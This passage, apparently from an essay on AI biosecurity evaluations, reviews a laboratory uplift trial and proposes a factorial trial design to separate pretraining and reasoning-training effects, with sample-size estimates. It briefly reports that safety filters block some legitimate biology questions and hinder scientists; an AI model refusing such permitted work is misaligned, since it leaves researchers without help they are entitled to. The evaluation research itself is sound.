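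The laboratory trial supports much of this criticism. Models that beat most virologists on written tests gave novices a modest advantage at best in the laboratory. Newer tests share this weakness. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan DNA work, comes with the warning that it does not measure whether models improve results at the bench. OpenAI has tried to get closer to real experiments. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes one new OpenAI test in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics have run but not published, and another that simulates laboratory automation.

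Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that failing to rule out danger was reason enough to act, though they had never claimed that high scores proved danger. Ho and Berg largely agreed, and this seems a reasonable rule for deciding when to add safeguards. Proof would require a laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

Under the same reasoning, however, no later model can be ruled out once the question sets are too easy, even if it gives a novice little help. The filters also block some legitimate biology questions, which hinders scientists. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests. A developer could then tighten its safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. This works only if the company can still change a model after release, so it does not suit models whose weights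 anyone can download.

### A trial that could separate the stages

Trials like these can show whether a gain matters to people, but so far they have provided very little evidence about which stage of development produced it. In the laboratory trial, participants could switch freely between the heavily pretrained GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Sorting the results by model afterwards would not help much, because participants chose their own models and often used several. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) similarly criticizes biology evaluations in general, including both novice studies, for not identifying which part of the system changed the answer.

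A better design would start with two base models, one from a much larger pretraining run than the other, and give both the same ordinary fine-tuning. The developer would then train a copy of each with the same reasoning reinforcement learning. Four groups of participants would each use a different one of the four resulting models, and a fifth group would use only the internet.

| | Smaller pretraining run | Larger pretraining run |
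|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | Group A | Group B |
| With reasoning reinforcement learning | Group C | Group D |

If each letter stands for that group's average score, B − A is the effect of larger pretraining without reinforcement learning, and D − C is its effect with reinforcement learning. C − A is the effect of reinforcement learning with smaller pretraining, and D − B is its effect with larger pretraining. The difference (D − C) − (B − A) is positive if the two kinds of training strengthen each other, as the chess experiments suggest they do.

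Every group would need the same tools and scaffold, because these can make a system more capable than the bare model, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes. Testing the effect of tools as well would mean running all four groups with and without them. Participants could be kept unaware of which of the four models they had, which is impossible when the comparison is with no model. The analysis should allow for the possibility that a model hinders participants as well as helps them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

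The main obstacle is the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the gap that Active Site saw in cell culture, 55.3% against 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group, more than the whole trial had. One stage of training would probably account for only part of the gap. If it accounted for half, each group would need about 800 people.

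Computer-based tasks need far fewer participants than laboratory trials. Detecting a rise from 17% to 25% takes about 400 answers per group, and one person can give dozens, switching among the four models between tasks. The number of answers needed would be higher in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A sensible plan would be to compare all four models on computer-based tasks first, then run laboratory trials with only the two that differ most.

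Getting the models for this trial would probably be harder than funding it. No company has released four models that differ only in these two ways, so a developer would have to train some of them specially and give the researchers access to them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says most of the costs were fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once people have been recruited.
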